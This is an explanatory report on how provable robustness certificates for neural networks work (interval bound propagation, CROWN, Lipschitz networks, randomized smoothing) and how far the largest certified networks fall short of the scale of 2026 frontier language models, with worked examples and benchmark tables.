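# How far the largest certifiably robust neural networks are from frontier model scale

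## What a robustness certificate proves, and how large frontier models are

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output by passing it through layers of simple computing units called neurons. Training adjusts the numerical weights on the connections between neurons, and these weights make up nearly all of the network's parameters. A network that classifies photographs well can still misclassify one that has been altered too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example, and they have proposed many defences. For most of these defences, the evidence is that the network withstood the attacks its designers tried. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) point out in *LipNeXt* that a network that passes current tests may still fail against a stronger attack invented later.

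A robustness certificate guarantees that a network's output stays the same for every input within a stated set around a given input. The set is usually small, for instance all images that differ from one photograph by no more than a fixed amount, but the guarantee holds against any attack within it, including attacks developed later.

Frontier models, the most capable current general-purpose AI systems, are far larger than the image classifiers on which researchers developed robustness certificates. The gap depends on the size of the certified network, the computation the certificate requires, and the strength of the property it guarantees. A very large network may have a certificate for a much weaker property than a tiny network does.

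### Local robustness, norms and certified accuracy

The property behind most certificates is local robustness. In the definition that Hu and colleagues use, a classifier F is locally robust at an input x, with radius ε, if

F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε.

The radius ε is the size of the largest perturbation that the certificate covers. The norm, written with the double bars, is the rule for measuring that size. Most papers use one of two norms. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one input value. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. If an attacker changes three input values by 0.3, 0 and 0.4, the change has an L-infinity size of 0.4 and an L2 size of 0.5.

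A certificate proves that a network is locally robust at an input, but a network can be robust there without anyone being able to prove it. Researchers compare certification methods by certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the method certifies at a stated radius. If a network classifies 800 of 1,000 test images correctly and a method certifies 500 of those 800 at radius 0.5, the certified accuracy at that radius is 50 per cent. Certified accuracy can never exceed ordinary accuracy, and it falls or stays level as the radius grows. Some papers abbreviate it as CRA or VRA, or report its complement, the verified error.

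Each certificate covers the set around a single input, so a new photograph needs a new certificate. If the network misclassifies the photograph, the certificate guarantees only that it stays wrong throughout the set. Safety engineers usually want a different quantity. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) uses one from the industrial safety standard IEC 61508, the probability that a system fails on a randomly drawn demand, weighted by how often each kind of input occurs in use. Proving local robustness at a thousand test images does not determine that probability, because most of the inputs a deployed system receives lie outside all thousand sets.

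Robustness is only one of the properties that a verifier, the program that searches for the proof, can check. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) states the general problem as deciding whether some output property holds for every input in an admissible set. In practice, a verifier looks for a counterexample, and the property holds if none can exist. For ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system with only a handful of inputs, the properties concern physical variables. Local robustness is the most widely studied property, partly because it can be specified without describing a correct answer, since it requires only that the answer not change.

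### How small the usual radii are

ImageNet, the standard large benchmark for image classification, consists of photographs in 1,000 categories. Networks commonly process them at 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 150,528 input values, each scaled to between 0 and 1. Hu and colleagues report their ImageNet results at multiple radii, including an L2 radius of 1.

An L2 change of 1 spread evenly over all 150,528 values alters each by 1/√150,528, or about 0.0026. Image files usually store each colour value as one of 256 levels, so this is about two-thirds of one level. Brightening the whole photograph by one level would be unnoticeable, but it is an L2 change of about 1.5 and so falls outside the certificate. An attacker could instead concentrate an L2 change of 1 on fewer values, taking one colour value in one pixel from zero to full intensity or changing a hundred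 values by 0.1 each. A visible sticker, a rotation or a change of lighting lies far outside the certificate.

The visual effect of a given radius also depends on image size. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two smaller benchmarks, use 32 by 32 pixel images with 3,072 values each. An L2 change of 1 spread evenly over such an image changes each value by 0.018, or between four and five levels. The same radius is therefore not equally demanding on CIFAR and ImageNet.

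Radii in different norms are harder still to compare. An L-infinity radius of 0.01, which Vorobyov and Ilyushin use in one of their experiments, would allow every value of an image to move by about two and a half levels at once. On a 224 by 224 photograph, such a change can have an L2 length of up to 3.9. An L2 certificate of radius 1 on the same photograph guarantees an L-infinity radius of only 0.0026. A certified accuracy therefore gives little idea of how strong the guarantee is unless it comes with the norm, radius and input size.

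### Proofs, statistical guarantees and the answer "unknown"

A deterministic certificate proves that no input in the set changes the output. A probabilistic certificate comes from random sampling, and it can be wrong with a small probability that the user fixes in advance. If that probability is one in a thousand, someone who issues 10,000 certificates should expect at most about ten to be false. A correct probabilistic certificate still covers every perturbation in the set, because the failure probability describes the sampling procedure, not the share of perturbations that change the output.

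Deterministic verifiers are either complete, meaning they decide every query given enough time, or incomplete, meaning they are faster but may return "unknown". Vorobyov and Ilyushin give a small example of how an incomplete verifier can fail to decide. The inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and the network computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂, y₂ = x₁ − x₂ and z = y₁ + y₂. Since x₂ cancels, z equals 2x₁ and lies between −2 and 2. A method that keeps only a lower and an upper bound for each quantity bounds y₁ and y₂ between −2 and 2. It doesn't track that they depend on the same inputs, so it bounds z between −4 and 4 and cannot confirm that z stays below 3, even though it does. These bounds are correct but loose, where looseness is the distance between the bound a method proves and the true worst case.

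Complete verifiers remove the looseness by splitting the problem into cases. Many networks use the ReLU, a function that passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. If the bounds show that a neuron's input is always positive or always negative within the set, the neuron behaves as a linear function. If the input can take either sign, the verifier may have to treat the two possibilities separately, and each additional such neuron can double the number of cases. Thirty such neurons give up to about a billion cases, and three hundred give up to about 10⁹⁰. Good bounds let a verifier discard most cases early, but no known method avoids this growth for every network. The paper that introduced Reluplex, an early verifier, proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, and no NP-complete problem has a known algorithm that is fast in every case. Vorobyov and Ilyushin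 judge verification to be at least as hard for the smooth functions used in many newer networks, such as the GELU, but its exact difficulty for them is unknown.

Most certificates on large networks come from four families of methods. Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes a lower and an upper bound for each neuron, layer by layer. Interval training also computes these bounds during training, so that the network learns weights that keep them narrow.

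Linear bound propagation bounds each output by linear functions of the input, which preserves many of the dependencies that plain intervals lose. CROWN is its best-known method. The verifier α,β-CROWN combines CROWN with case-splitting and won the annual verification competition VNN-COMP every year from 2021 to 2024.

Lipschitz architectures limit how much a network's output can change per unit of change in its input, a bound called the Lipschitz constant. The certified radius is the network's margin, meaning the lead of its chosen answer over the alternatives, divided by that constant.

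Randomized smoothing classifies many copies of an input, each with different random noise added, and derives a probabilistic guarantee from the vote. The guarantee holds for the voting procedure, not for a single run of the underlying network.

### What "size" means to a verifier

Developers usually describe a network's size by its parameter count, but this is often a poor guide to how hard the network is to verify. The weights are fixed, while the value of each neuron can vary across the set of allowed inputs. Methods that propagate bounds must therefore bound each neuron and choose an approximation for it, and a complete verifier may also have to split on it.

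A network can have far more parameters than neurons, or far fewer. In one memory test, Vorobyov and Ilyushin computed CROWN bounds for a network with 4,096 inputs and a single hidden layer of 262,144 neurons. Every input connects to every neuron, so the layer has about 1.07 billion weights. The calculation fitted on one graphics processor, with peak memory use of about 27 gigabytes. A convolutional layer, the standard component of image classifiers, applies the same few weights at every position in the image. With 64 filters of 3 by 3 pixels on a 224 by 224 colour photograph, it has 1,728 weights (leaving out a few additive constants) and about 3.2 million neurons. It has about twelve times as many neurons as the layer in the memory test, but about 600,000 times fewer weights.

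Memory measurements support the same conclusion. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin ran α,β-CROWN with case-splitting, the adjustable quantities that the verifier stores for each neuron filled the memory, and the weight matrices were not the bottleneck. A 2023 survey by Bensalem and colleagues divided methods for checking local robustness into those limited by the number of neurons and those limited by the number of input values an attacker may change.

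Input dimension also matters because a verifier can split the set of inputs instead of the neurons. Cutting each input's range in half makes only 32 boxes for a control network with five inputs, but for a CIFAR image it makes 2³⁰⁷² boxes, a number with 925 digits.

Weights still matter because they take up memory and determine how much computation each pass through the network requires. They also matter a great deal for methods that constrain them during training, as Lipschitz architectures do. Parameter counts are the figures developers publish most often, so comparisons usually start with them.

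### Frontier models in 2026

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model's context length is the maximum number of tokens it can handle at once. Many of the largest models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which a layer contains many alternative blocks of neurons, called experts, and a small component called the router selects a few of them for each token. The total parameters of such a model are all of its weights, and its active parameters are those it uses for any one token.

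OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish no parameter counts for their leading closed models, so any figure for those models is an outside estimate. Developers who release their weights publish the counts. DeepSeek (2026) gives them in the model card for DeepSeek V4, Mistral (2026) on its documentation page for Mistral Large 4, and Moonshot AI in the model card for its largest model, *Kimi K3*. The figures for Ergo, which Amazon announced on 1 December 2026, come from *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model* (Shivam, 2026).

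| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Context length (tokens) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 1 million | DeepSeek |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 1,048,576 | Moonshot AI |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1.05 trillion | 52 billion | 1 million | Mistral |
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 55 billion | 1 million | Shivam |

The reported number of active parameters in Mistral Large 4 has changed. Exame's *Mistral lança modelo de IA focado em empresas* (2026), published when the preview came out in October, gave 49 billion, citing Mistral's technical documentation. Mistral's page of 5 November gives 52 billion.

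The sizes of these open models are a reasonable estimate of the sizes of closed ones, though not a measurement. According to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, Kimi K3 finished just behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on many benchmarks. Moonshot AI promised to release Kimi K3's weights by late July 2026, which would make it the largest open-weight model known at that time.

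The total counts in the table are 20 to 33 times the active ones, so the choice between them changes any comparison with a certified network by the same factor. Neither count is quite right for a verifier. The model uses only the active weights on a single input, but a certificate covers a whole set of inputs, and a small perturbation may lead the router to pick different experts. The proof then has to include every expert the router could pick for some input in the set, which can be many more than the model uses on any one input.

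Moonshot AI publishes enough detail about Kimi K3 for a rough estimate of the other measures of size. The model has 93 layers, one of which is an ordinary dense layer. Each of the other 92 has two shared experts and 896 routed experts, and the router selects 16 of the routed experts for each token. Each routed expert has 3,072 neurons. If the shared experts have the same width and process every token, each token passes through 92 × 18 × 3,072, or about 5.1 million, of the model's roughly 254 million expert neurons. These counts leave out the attention mechanism, the part of each layer that relates tokens to one another.

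The model applies the same weights at every token, so the number of neuron values grows with the length of the text while the parameter count stays at 2.8 trillion. A 1,000-token prompt involves about 5 billion expert-neuron values, and a full context about 5 trillion. The input also grows, because the model turns each token into a vector. If that vector has 7,168 numbers, the width Moonshot AI lists for the attention layers, 1,000 tokens amount to about 7 million input values. A full context amounts to about 7.5 billion, roughly 50,000 times as many as a 224 by 224 photograph.

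Developers have reasons to keep contexts long, because running them now takes less computation. *Towards Highly Efficient Million-Token Context Intelligence* (2026), DeepSeek's technical report on V4, states that V4 Pro uses 27 per cent as much computation per token as its predecessor, V3.2, in a million-token context. That saving applies to ordinary use of the model, but a verifier that must bound every neuron at every token still has more bounds to compute as the text gets longer.

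The last measure of size is the number of possible outputs. An ImageNet classifier chooses among 1,000 categories. Hu and colleagues certify that choice by breaking it into two-way comparisons and taking the smallest of the resulting radii. Kimi K3 chooses each token from a vocabulary of about 160,000, so a one-token answer has about 160 times as many possibilities as an ImageNet classification, and a ten-token answer has about 10⁵².

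Mistral Large 4 also has a vision encoder of 1.6 billion parameters, which converts images into a form the language model can use. The encoder alone is about as large as the largest networks of Hu and colleagues, who report models of 1 to 2 billion parameters. The next table compares those networks with examples from the other three families.

| Method | Example | Input | Kind of guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
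| Interval training | Image classifiers on reduced ImageNet photographs | 64 by 64 pixels (12,288 values) | Deterministic |
| Linear bound propagation | Residual network on CIFAR-100, from Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026 | 32 by 32 pixels (3,072 values) | Deterministic, from a complete verifier |
| Lipschitz architecture | LipNeXt, 1 to 2 billion parameters, from Hu and colleagues, 2026 | ImageNet photographs | Deterministic |
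| Randomized smoothing | Large pretrained image classifiers | ImageNet photographs at full resolution | Probabilistic |

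## Interval training: ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels

Interval bound propagation (IBP) needs less computation than any other way of computing a deterministic certificate for an ordinary network. Computing its bounds takes about as much work as two normal passes through the network, but on most networks the bounds are far too wide to certify anything. *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) showed that interval training can narrow the bounds enough to certify image classifiers. Most certified training still relies on this idea.

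### How the bounds pass through a network

IBP describes the possible values of each neuron by a centre μ and a radius r. At the input, the centre is the original image and every value has radius ε. A linear layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights W and adds a vector of constants b. It changes the centre and radius as follows:

μ_new = Wμ + b

r_new = |W| r

Here |W| is the matrix W with every negative weight made positive. Suppose a neuron has weights 1 and −2, a constant of 0.3, and two inputs with centres 0.6 and 0.4, both with radius 0.1. The new centre is 0.6 − 0.8 + 0.3 = 0.1. The new radius is 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.3, because the neuron's value is most extreme when one input moves up and the other moves down. The value lies between −0.2 and 0.4.

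The output of a ReLU never falls when its input rises, so IBP applies the ReLU to both ends of the interval. The interval from −0.2 to 0.4 becomes 0 to 0.4, and the next layer starts from a centre of 0.2 and a radius of 0.2.

The last layer gives each class a score, called a logit, and the network chooses the class with the highest score. IBP certifies an image if the lower bound on the correct class's logit is higher than the upper bound on every other class's logit, because then no perturbation within the radius can change the answer. For example, if "cat" is correct and scores at least 2.1, while no other class can score more than 1.8, the image is certified. If the upper bound for "dog" were 2.4, IBP could not certify the image. The network might still be robust, since the input that gives "cat" its lowest score may differ from the one that gives "dog" its highest. Gowal and colleagues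 reduce this problem by merging the last layer with the comparison and bounding the difference between two logits directly.

Their training loss combines the ordinary logits z with the worst-case logits ẑ:

L = κ ℓ(z, y) + (1 − κ) ℓ(ẑ, y)

Here y is the correct class, and ℓ is the cross-entropy, a standard penalty that shrinks as the network assigns more probability to the correct class. κ balances fitting the data against keeping the bounds narrow. Training on the full radius from the start is unstable, so Gowal and colleagues begin with ε = 0 and raise it slowly while lowering κ from 1 to 1/2.

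### Why the bounds widen with depth

The rule for the radius is exact for each neuron in a single linear layer. The looseness comes from applying it repeatedly, because IBP ignores the dependencies between neurons. A layer with two inputs and two outputs is enough to show how fast it grows. Let

W = (1/√2) × [[1, 1], [1, −1]]

so that the outputs are y₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and y₂ = (x₁ − x₂)/√2. If both inputs have radius r, both outputs have radius √2 r. Each of these intervals is correct, since y₁ reaches √2 r when both inputs equal r. At that point, however, y₂ is zero, so the two outputs cannot both be at their maximum.

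Applying the same layer again restores the input exactly, because (y₁ + y₂)/√2 = x₁, so the true radius is r again. IBP gives a radius of 2r because it treats y₁ and y₂ as independent. Each layer multiplies the IBP radius by √2, so after 32 layers it has grown by a factor of 2¹⁶, or 65,536, even though the network's output equals its input. If ε is 1/255, IBP gives an interval of about ±257 for a value that can move by only about 0.004.

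IBP can widen intervals much more in wider layers. A matrix of the same kind with 1,024 inputs and outputs has entries of 1/32 and −1/32, so the absolute weights in each row add up to 32. Two such layers also restore the input, but IBP widens the interval by a factor of 1,024, and after four layers the factor exceeds a million. Many Lipschitz architectures use matrices like these because they preserve the Euclidean length of a perturbation.

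### How training narrows the bounds, and what it costs

For two consecutive linear layers W₁ and W₂, the exact radius is |W₂W₁| r, while IBP computes |W₂| |W₁| r. The two are equal when the paths between any pair of neurons do not cancel, for instance when all the weights are positive. Training can therefore narrow the bounds by shrinking weights or removing cancellations. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, cite earlier work showing that IBP training improves "propagation tightness", a measure of how close the layer-by-layer intervals are to the tightest possible.

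Gowal and colleagues observed this in a small network with three hidden layers of 100 neurons, trained on 13 points in a plane. The interval bounds began far outside the set of outputs the network could produce and moved closer to it over 800 training steps. On larger networks, the researchers compared IBP with a near-exact solver limited to ten minutes per image. For CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity radius of 8/255, IBP gave a verified error of 68.44 per cent and the solver 67.96 per cent, so the IBP bounds were only slightly loose. At 2/255 the figures were 55.88 and 49.98 per cent, so the solver certified almost six more images in every hundred than IBP did.

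In the same experiments, interval training reduced ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 83.3 per cent with standard training to 70.2 per cent at radius 2/255 and 49.5 per cent at 8/255. The drop grows with the radius, probably because a network whose weights must be small and mostly free of cancellation has fewer ways to separate similar classes.

Training on tighter linear bounds usually gives worse networks than training on intervals, even though tighter bounds would constrain the weights less. Melis and colleagues report one explanation from earlier research, that tighter bounds make the training loss less continuous and so harder to minimise. Researchers therefore tend to train with intervals and use more precise methods, such as CROWN, to certify the finished network.

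### The 2019 ImageNet network

The largest network that Gowal and colleagues certified was a WideResNet-10-10, a convolutional image classifier with ten layers, each ten times as wide as in the basic design. They trained it on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, with the images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. The perturbation radius was 1/255 in the L-infinity norm, which allows every colour value to change by up to one level.

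The network has about 8 million parameters and 1.8 million hidden neurons. Counting the weights in the standard WideResNet layout gives the same number of parameters, with about 7.4 million in the convolutions and 0.64 million in the final layer. Gowal and colleagues had also trained a network on CIFAR-10 with 17 million parameters but 230,000 hidden neurons. Their description of the ImageNet network as the largest verified beyond vacuous bounds is therefore correct by neuron count but not by parameter count.

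A "vacuous" classifier here is one that gives the same answer for every image. It is perfectly robust, but with 1,000 equally common classes it is right only 0.1 per cent of the time. The WideResNet had a verified error of 93.87 per cent, or a certified accuracy of 6.13 per cent.

| Training method | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 51.16% | 0.00% | None obtained |
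| Adversarial | 48.48% | 29.97% | None obtained |
| Interval (IBP) | 15.96% | 9.12% | 6.13% |

The attack in the table is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly adjusts an image in the direction that most increases the network's error. Adversarial training, which trains the network on images altered this way, gave much better resistance to PGD than interval training did, but no guarantee against other attacks.

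For the interval-trained network, the true share of images that are both correct and robust lies between the 6.13 per cent that IBP certified and the 9.12 per cent that were still classified correctly under attack. A verifier with tighter bounds could therefore have raised the certified figure by at most three percentage points, and Gowal and colleagues found a complete solver too slow to run on this network. Training the network to have narrow bounds had a larger effect, lowering its ordinary accuracy by 35 points.

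Kimi K3 has about 350,000 times as many total parameters as the WideResNet, but the difference in neurons is much smaller. Each token passes through roughly 5.1 million of Kimi K3's expert neurons, about three times the WideResNet's total. Counted across a 1,000-token prompt, the ratio is about 2,800.

### Certified training in 2026

Recent methods train on intervals much less than Gowal and colleagues did. They mix the worst-case bound, which overstates the danger, with the result of an actual attack, which understates it. A number α sets the weight of the interval bound. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, computes the lead of the correct class under attack and the lower bound that IBP gives for the same lead, and trains on the mixture

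(1 − α) × lead under attack + α × lead guaranteed by IBP.

For the 64 by 64 ImageNet photographs, α is 0.005. Even at this small weight, the interval term can affect training because loose bounds can be very large. When Melis and colleagues lowered a similar weight on Tiny ImageNet, a benchmark of 200 classes at 64 by 64 pixels, ordinary accuracy kept rising, but certified accuracy rose at first and then dropped sharply as the network became too hard to verify.

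Networks trained like this usually need a complete verifier afterwards, because their interval bounds are wider than those of a network trained on intervals alone. De Palma tries IBP and CROWN first, then allows up to 600 seconds of case-splitting per image. Training on ImageNet took about four days on one GPU, and verification took roughly twelve days.

De Palma adds distillation, in which a "student" network learns to imitate a "teacher", as do Melis and colleagues. The teacher was adversarially trained and resists attacks well, but is almost impossible to certify. De Palma trains the student to match the teacher's last hidden layer, while Melis and colleagues train it to match the teacher's output probabilities. On 64 by 64 ImageNet, De Palma's distillation raised ordinary accuracy from 26.41 to 28.62 per cent and certified accuracy from 13.56 to 14.12 per cent, averaged over six runs.

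The student still loses much of the teacher's accuracy. In De Palma's first ImageNet run, ordinary accuracy was 40.30 per cent for the teacher and 28.17 per cent for the student. The verifier certified none of the first 500 test images for the teacher and 5.6 per cent of them for the student. On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, the student that Melis and colleagues trained was almost 20 percentage points less accurate than its teacher.

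The next table gives strong 2026 results for each benchmark. All networks use ReLUs, and all radii are in the L-infinity norm. The Tiny ImageNet row comes from *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026), a study that retuned existing methods.

| Benchmark | Image size | Radius | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
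| CIFAR-10 | 32 by 32 | 2/255 | 79.21% | 65.08% | Melis and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 by 32 | 8/255 | 53.69% | 35.84% | Melis and colleagues |
| Tiny ImageNet | 64 by 64 | 1/255 | 39.75% | 30.67% | Kaulen and colleagues |
| ImageNet, reduced | 64 by 64 | 1/255 | 28.62% | 14.12% | De Palma |

Certified accuracy on 64 by 64 ImageNet has more than doubled since 2019, at the same radius. Better training explains only part of the rise, because De Palma used a complete verifier, which is more precise than the interval bounds Gowal and colleagues used. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the gain since 2019 is less than four percentage points. SortNet, a specialised Lipschitz architecture, reaches 40.39 per cent there, more than any of the ReLU networks.

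### How much of the progress is tuning

Certified training trades ordinary accuracy against certified accuracy, and settings such as κ, α and the training radius determine the balance. Researchers have usually published one or two points on this trade-off for each method, often with settings chosen by hand. A new method can therefore look better than an old one because its inventors tuned it more carefully or chose a more favourable point.

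Kaulen and colleagues tuned each of four methods with 300 automated trials per benchmark. For each method, they looked for the highest certified accuracy at each level of ordinary accuracy. They then ran a complete verifier, α,β-CROWN, on the most promising networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

Retuning improved the older methods beyond their published results. CROWN-IBP, an early method that combines interval bounds with linear ones, had published accuracies on CIFAR-10 of 71.52 per cent ordinary and 53.97 per cent certified at a radius of 2/255. Retuning raised these to 76.78 and 59.86 per cent. Newer methods were still ahead at this radius, and they also improved with tuning. On Tiny ImageNet, the best certified accuracy for one of them, MTL-IBP, rose from 27.73 to 30.67 per cent.

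At the larger CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255, the differences in certified accuracy nearly disappeared. Plain IBP reached 35.35 per cent certified accuracy and 50.98 per cent ordinary accuracy, while MTL-IBP reached 35.27 and 54.18 per cent. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that certified training has made only marginal progress at larger radii since the first IBP work. This matters for certifying stronger properties, because most of the recent gains come from small radii, where the permitted change is hardest to see.

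The study also found that researchers commonly choose their settings on the same test images they use to report results. Kaulen and colleagues did this in their main experiments to keep the comparison fair, and De Palma did it too. When Kaulen and colleagues instead tuned on a separate fifth of the CIFAR-10 training images, the results were almost always worse at both radii. Some of that drop may come from training on fewer images, if the final networks were also trained without that fifth. Even so, the accuracies in the table above are probably somewhat higher than the same networks would achieve on new photographs.

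### Larger networks and full-size photographs

The standard network for certified training in 2026 is CNN7, a seven-layer convolutional network. De Palma, Melis and colleagues, and Kaulen and colleagues all use it. It has essentially the same layout as the large CIFAR-10 network from 2019, so it has about 17 million parameters on CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, De Palma doubled the width of the second-to-last layer to 1,024 neurons. If the convolutions reduce each image to 16 by 16 positions before that layer, this version has about 35 million parameters, over four times as many as the 2019 WideResNet, and 0.8 million hidden neurons, fewer than half as many.

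De Palma's comparison of published results includes no network interval-trained on ImageNet photographs larger than 64 by 64 pixels. It compares accuracies, not network sizes, so one of the intermediate results may come from a network larger than the WideResNet. But the field has clearly not moved to steadily larger networks the way developers of language models have.

Computation is only a partial explanation. A full 224 by 224 photograph has about twelve times as many pixels as a reduced one, so the WideResNet would need about 22 million neurons to process it. The interval calculation would grow roughly in proportion, and modern hardware could handle it. But the larger network would be much harder to check with a complete verifier, and without one the recent training methods lose much of their advantage.

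The other obstacle is that larger networks have not reliably performed better. Kaulen and colleagues tested narrower, wider, shallower and deeper versions of CNN7 on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255. The wide version did very well, but the standard CNN7 was better at some points on the trade-off, as was a five-layer network for two methods. The limit of 300 seconds per image may have favoured the smaller networks. Among deterministic methods, Hu and colleagues obtained the clearest gains from size on ImageNet, using billion-parameter Lipschitz networks with L2 certificates.

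## Linear bound propagation: memory limits on image classifiers

Recent interval-trained networks need a more precise verifier after training, and most researchers use α,β-CROWN, which works by linear bound propagation. The method doesn't require special training and can compute correct bounds for a finished network made of standard layers, as certifying a developer's existing model would require. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, the practical limit is the memory of the GPU that runs the verifier.

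### Two lines around each ReLU

CROWN needs a range for the input of every neuron, from a lowest value l to a highest value u. A neuron whose range is entirely positive or entirely negative is already linear, so CROWN copies it exactly. Only the neurons whose range includes zero, which researchers call unstable, need an approximation. CROWN encloses each of them between two straight lines:

λx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l)

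The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph over the range. The lower line passes through the origin, and its slope λ can be any number between 0 and 1.

The neuron in the interval example above had a range from −0.2 to 0.4, so its upper line is ⅔(x + 0.2). When x is 0, the ReLU returns 0, but the line allows values up to 0.13. This gap makes the bounds loose, and it grows with the range. For a range from −r to r, the gap is r/2 at its widest.

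IBP would keep only the interval from 0 to 0.4 for this neuron. The two lines also preserve how the output depends on x, so that dependence can still cancel against other terms in a later layer.

### The backward pass

CROWN begins at the output and works towards the input. Suppose it needs a lower bound on the difference between two logits, which is a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer. It replaces every neuron that has a positive weight with its lower line, and every neuron that has a negative weight with its upper line. The result is a linear function of the layer's inputs, and therefore of the neurons one layer further back. CROWN repeats the replacement until it reaches the input x, which gives

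difference ≥ a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ + c

for every input in the set. If the set contains all inputs within an L-infinity radius ε of an image, the lowest value of the right-hand side is its value at the image minus ε(|a₁| + … + |aₙ|). The verifier certifies the image if this number is positive for every competing class.

A network with one input and two neurons shows why this is tighter than intervals. Let x lie between −1 and 1, and let

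p = ReLU(x), q = ReLU(−x), z = p − q − x.

The last term is a residual connection, which carries a layer's input past the layer unchanged. Networks with such connections are called residual networks, or ResNets. Here p − q always equals x, so z is zero.

IBP bounds p and q between 0 and 1, and so z between −2 and 2. CROWN with λ = 1 uses p ≥ x and q ≤ (1 − x)/2, which gives z ≥ x − (1 − x)/2 − x = (x − 1)/2, with a minimum of −1. CROWN's lower bound is tighter because some of the x terms cancel before it substitutes numbers, whereas IBP has already discarded the dependence of p and q on x.

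CROWN's bounds depend on the slope λ chosen for the lower line, and they aren't always tighter than interval bounds. For a single ReLU on the range from −1 to 1, the lower line with λ = 1 allows an output of −1, while interval bounds correctly give a minimum of 0.

CROWN must also compute ranges for the hidden neurons, by starting a separate backward pass at each hidden layer. The coefficients in each pass form a matrix, which Vorobyov and Ilyushin call A, with a row for each neuron that CROWN is bounding and a column for each neuron in the layer the pass has reached. Between two layers of 4,096 neurons, A is as large as the weight matrix.

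The matrix can be far larger for convolutional layers. VGG-16, a standard ImageNet architecture from 2014, has 3.2 million neurons in each of its first two layers. A full matrix between them would have about 10 trillion entries and take 41 terabytes. Each neuron in the second layer depends on only a 3 by 3 patch of the first, so each row has only 576 non-zero entries, and storing just the non-zero entries of the whole matrix takes about 7.4 gigabytes. Verifiers can also skip neurons that a method needing less computation has already shown to be stable. But the patches widen as the pass goes back through more layers, so the rows for later layers have more non-zero entries.

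### Adjusting the slopes and splitting into cases

α-CROWN treats the slope λ of each unstable neuron as an adjustable number, and uses gradient ascent to find the slopes that give the best bound. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a correct bound, so the search can stop at any point. In the example, the lower bound becomes

z ≥ (λ − ½)x − ½

With λ = ½ the x term vanishes, and the bound improves from −1 to −½. No other slope does better.

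Branch-and-bound, the case-splitting that complete verifiers use, removes the remaining looseness. A single split on the sign of x makes both neurons linear. If x is at least 0, then p = x and q = 0, so z = 0. If x is negative, then p = 0 and q = −x, so z is again 0.

| Method | Lower bound on z | Upper bound on z |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −2 | 2 |
| CROWN, slopes set to 1 | −1 | 1 |
| α-CROWN | −0.5 | 0.5 |
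| Branch-and-bound, one split | 0 | 0 |

Large networks can need many splits. β-CROWN, the part of α,β-CROWN that handles them, adds each split to the backward pass through an extra adjustable number, β, instead of solving a separate optimisation problem (a linear program) for every case. A GPU can then process thousands of cases at once as a batch of matrix multiplications. An extension, BICCOS, derives new constraints from the cases already examined, which reduces the number of further splits.

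### The largest networks in the verification competition

GPUPoly, a verifier from 2021, applies linear bounds with algorithms written for GPUs. Müller and colleagues reported using it to prove robustness for a 34-layer residual network with about a million neurons. The 2019 WideResNet had more, at 1.8 million, but GPUPoly uses tighter bounds than IBP.

The annual competition VNN-COMP compares verification tools on benchmarks proposed by research groups and companies. Each benchmark contains many instances, and each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool solves an instance by proving the property or finding a counterexample. The time limits in a benchmark normally add up to at most six hours. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports that α,β-CROWN won again in 2025, running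 on a GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory. It also won in 2026, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026). Vibecheck, a verifier that two researchers at Stony Brook University made in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code, came second that year.

The next table gives α,β-CROWN's 2025 results on the benchmarks with the largest networks or inputs, along with two harder image benchmarks.

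| Network | Parameters | Input values that may vary | Instances | Proved | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 on ImageNet | 138 million | From one pixel to all 150,528 values | 18 | 17 | 1 |
| Image generator joined to a second network that checks its images | Up to 68 million | 5 | 21 | 9 | 12 |
| Two-level lattice networks | Up to 67 million | 2 | 32 | 15 | 17 |
| Networks for databases and video streaming | Up to 37 million | 1 to 308 | 194 | 194 | 0 |
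| Residual network on Tiny ImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 137 | 38 |
| Residual networks on CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 100 | 29 |
| Collins Aerospace convolutional network | 1.8 million | 1.2 million | 6 | 0 | 6 |

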